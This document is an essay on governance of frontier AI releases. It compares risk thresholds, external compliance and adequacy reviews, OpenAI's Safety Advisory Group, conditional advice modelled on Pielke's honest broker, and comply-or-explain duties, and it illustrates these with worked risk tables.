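
Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it made the change openly. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient.

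The argument from competition has some force, but every developer can make it. Suppose a company's model carries a 0.5% risk of disaster, and a rival is about to sell a similar one to the same customers. Withholding the model might lower the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points. But if ten developers reason this way and each adds 0.1%, the total risk is about 1%.

Both companies put conditions on this reasoning. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but it must say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, must both approve the risk report if the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

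Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet match them. An evaluator could help establish whether either situation exists, but it would need evidence from inside several rival companies, which no single developer can provide.

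It is also hard to tell when a model is "highly capable". For now, the term means that the model could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Even with clear wording, an evaluator may face a result like METR's figure of 1.97.

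The same definition helps determine when Anthropic must let outsiders check its work. External review is required only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important evidence. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees judge whether each condition is met. Another amendment that April improved this arrangement by giving the trust the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

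A legal threshold would avoid the main problem, because it would bind competitors too. Anthropic holds a surprisingly similar view, that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

### What the EU Code and the audit proposals ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to set a threshold for acceptable risk, but lets them choose it. The European Commission published the final Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories define levels for each systemic risk, decide which levels are acceptable, and commit not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable.

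Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two main exceptions. They don't need an outside test if the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer's report to the AI Office must include any available reports from the evaluators and explain whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed. The Code doesn't call for evaluators to advise on whether the developer should release the model.

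OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company meets the Code. Under this framework, OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, which is looser than the Code's general rule. It also defines severe harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does, and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. An evaluator who reports that a model is within OpenAI's limits therefore needs to name the framework that sets them.

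Other proposals concern the company as well as the model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes reviews in which an outsider determines whether a developer is following its own framework. An adequacy review would have the harder task of assessing whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, can control the risk. When the paper was published, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had already committed to compliance reviews. Anthropic's current policy provides for a compliance review about once a year, limited to procedure.

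The difference between compliance and adequacy reviews matters when a company changes its policy, as Anthropic did. A compliance reviewer could have found Anthropic in breach of its old policy if it continued without adequate protections, but the same conduct might comply with the new one. Only an adequacy review would assess whether the new policy is good enough.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose a broader arrangement in which auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to continually assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four assurance levels, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. A higher level indicates a more thorough audit rather than a safer model, so an audit could conclude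 with high confidence that a company's practices are poor.

In both proposals, the assessor's main product is a judgment based on a standard, and that judgment is only as useful as the standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that standards for this work are at an early stage, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information.

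### One body tests and another advises

A developer or a government can also separate testing from advice. One team runs the tests and reports its findings. A second body combines these findings with other evidence, judges the risk and advises whoever makes the decision. The testers then have no recommendation to defend, and the advisers have more evidence than any single test provides.

OpenAI has an internal arrangement like this. Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. For a model above the threshold, a Safeguards Report then describes the planned protections and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger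 ones or a more limited release.

The group makes release recommendations, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as advice on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the go/no-go decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

This arrangement works best when the advisers are willing to disappoint the executives, and several of the rules make that harder. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI explains by saying the group has no power to "filibuster". That is reasonable for an advisory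 body, but these advisers are much less independent of the decision-maker than the transport board is of the airlines.

The advice can also remain secret. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and the reasoning behind each major deployment, but not the group's recommendation, though employees can request a summary of it. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the public could not tell whether management was following the group's advice or being more cautious than the group.

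The arrangement also needs testers who can report bad news. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders may now do more of the testing. In November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. That makes the findings more independent, but the advisers who weigh them still work for OpenAI. A government could do the reverse and appoint an outside panel to weigh findings from the developer's own staff.

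### Conditional advice and the honest broker

An evaluator who doesn't know how much risk the decision-maker will accept can make the advice conditional on that. An evaluator who writes "If you will not accept a risk above 0.1%, do not release this model" tells a cautious reader what to do without claiming that everyone should be cautious.

The political scientist Roger Pielke described a wider version in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He compared experts to people helping a visitor who wants dinner. An issue advocate recommends one restaurant. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as which restaurant is nearest. An honest broker hands over a guide to all the restaurants, with enough information for the visitor to choose. (Pielke's fourth type, the pure scientist, explains the principles of nutrition.)

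Pielke thinks facts can settle a decision when people share a goal and the science is fairly certain, as when a tornado is approaching and everyone wants to survive. A broker is most useful in disputes like the one over abortion, which facts can't settle because people want different things. Releasing a powerful model falls somewhere between these cases. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people disagree about how much benefit they would give up to make one less likely.

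A list of options can reveal choices that a yes-or-no question hides. Take the earlier model with a benefit B and a 0.5% risk of disaster, and the two decision-makers whose thresholds are 1% and 0.1% because they put the loss at 100B and 1,000B. Suppose the evaluator and the developer estimate the benefit and risk of two alternatives as well:

| Option | Benefit | Risk | Expected gain if the loss is 100B | Expected gain if the loss is 1,000B |
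|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | B | 0.5% | +0.5B | −4B |
| Release to vetted customers only | 0.4B | 0.02% | +0.38B | +0.2B |
| Repair the model and release it to everyone in a month | 0.9B | 0.08% | +0.82B | +0.1B |

If the only question were whether to release the model now, the first decision-maker would say yes and the second no. With all three options available, neither would release it now, because the first would do best to repair it and the second to restrict it to vetted customers. A report with only a go/no-go judgment would have led one of them to the wrong choice.

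Such a table takes much more work than a single estimate, and the evaluator may have to get estimates of the benefits from the developer, which has a reason to exaggerate the losses from a delay. The evaluator can also influence the result by choosing which options to include. Leaving out the repair, for example, would make an immediate release look better to the first decision-maker than it is. Pielke suggests that a group of experts with different views can do this work better than an individual, because someone is more likely to notice a missing option.

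Conditional advice also fails if nobody has to state a threshold in advance. A developer that sees an estimate of 0.5% can decide afterwards that it had always been willing to accept 0.6%. To prevent this, the developer could give the evaluator its threshold before the tests begin. Wide uncertainty is harder to fix. If the evaluator's estimate ranges from 0.05% to 5%, it includes both thresholds, and neither decision-maker can use the advice unless the evaluator can also defend an average.

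### A published recommendation that needs an answer

The evaluator can instead estimate the risk and publish a recommendation with its reasons, leaving the decision to the developer. The developer must then follow the recommendation or explain publicly why it will not, as the US transportation secretary must do with recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board.

Parts of this already exist. OpenAI voluntarily answered METR's recommendations on gpt-oss. Under its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk and lets them publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But its rules on external review do not require it to reply. Reviewers have 30 days to comment on a report about models that may already be on sale. Much of their advice can therefore affect only the company's later decisions.

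The EU Code requires a developer to tell the AI Office how the evaluators' input affected its decision, but it doesn't require the developer to make that explanation public or the evaluators to recommend anything.

An American-style 90-day deadline would be too long for AI. If OpenAI had received a recommendation on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, its reply would have been due on December 2, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. The duty to reply would work better if the developer had to reply before launch, with an exception for urgent releases such as security fixes.

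Companies can also comply with the duty and explain very little. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a governance code or explain any departures from it. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 of them between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the code rose over time, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that shareholders could not use to judge the decision. An AI developer could answer every recommendation by writing that it had "carefully considered all risks".

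A better rule would require the developer to state which part of the recommendation it disputes. The developer might think that the risk is lower than the evaluator estimated, that the benefit is larger, or that another safeguard would work as well. The evaluator could then publish a short response. This arrangement is still the most demanding for the evaluator, who has to weigh the benefits of a release and defend the result in public. If the evaluator has a narrow remit, it would be better to require explanations only for disputes over its advice on safeguards and let someone with more evidence judge the release as a whole.

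### The same 0.5% in four reports

Suppose an evaluator has estimated a 0.5% risk for the immediate release of the model in the table above. The key sentence of its report would depend on the design:

| Design | Key sentence |
|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | "The model is within the company's risk threshold of 1%." |
| Separate bodies | Testers: "We estimate the risk at 0.5%." Advisers: "We consider the possible loss 1,000 times as large as the benefit, and advise against release." |
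| Conditional advice | "We estimate the risk at 0.5%. Do not release the model if you will not accept a risk above 0.1%. If you accept up to 1%, the risk is within your threshold." |
| Comply or explain | "We estimate the risk at 0.5% and recommend withholding the model, because we would accept no more than 0.1%. The company must follow this advice or publish its reasons before launch." |

The developer learns least from the fixed threshold, because it chose the 1% itself and is told only that it may proceed. If it had chosen 0.1%, the same tests would have stopped the launch. With separate advice, the developer can see the exact claim it might dispute, that the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit. With conditional advice, it has to consult its own threshold. Under comply or explain, it gets much the same information as it would from separate advisers, but it has to respond publicly.

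The phrase "within the company's threshold" may mislead a minister, because a government that would accept only 0.1% would consider this model five times too risky. If the separate advisers work inside the company, the minister may never see what they wrote. Conditional advice is probably most useful to a minister with the power to stop the release, because the government can apply its own threshold. A minister without that power may get more from comply or explain, since the company's reply would show how it justified a risk the evaluator would not take.

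A member of the public who sees the first sentence will probably conclude that the model passed a safety test. If the advice is private, that person learns nothing. From the conditional report, they learn that the risk is about one in 200, but few people have had to decide what chance of disaster they would accept in return for a better AI model. Under comply or explain, they would at least learn that an expert objected and why the company went ahead anyway, and they could ask their representatives whether the company's answer was good enough.
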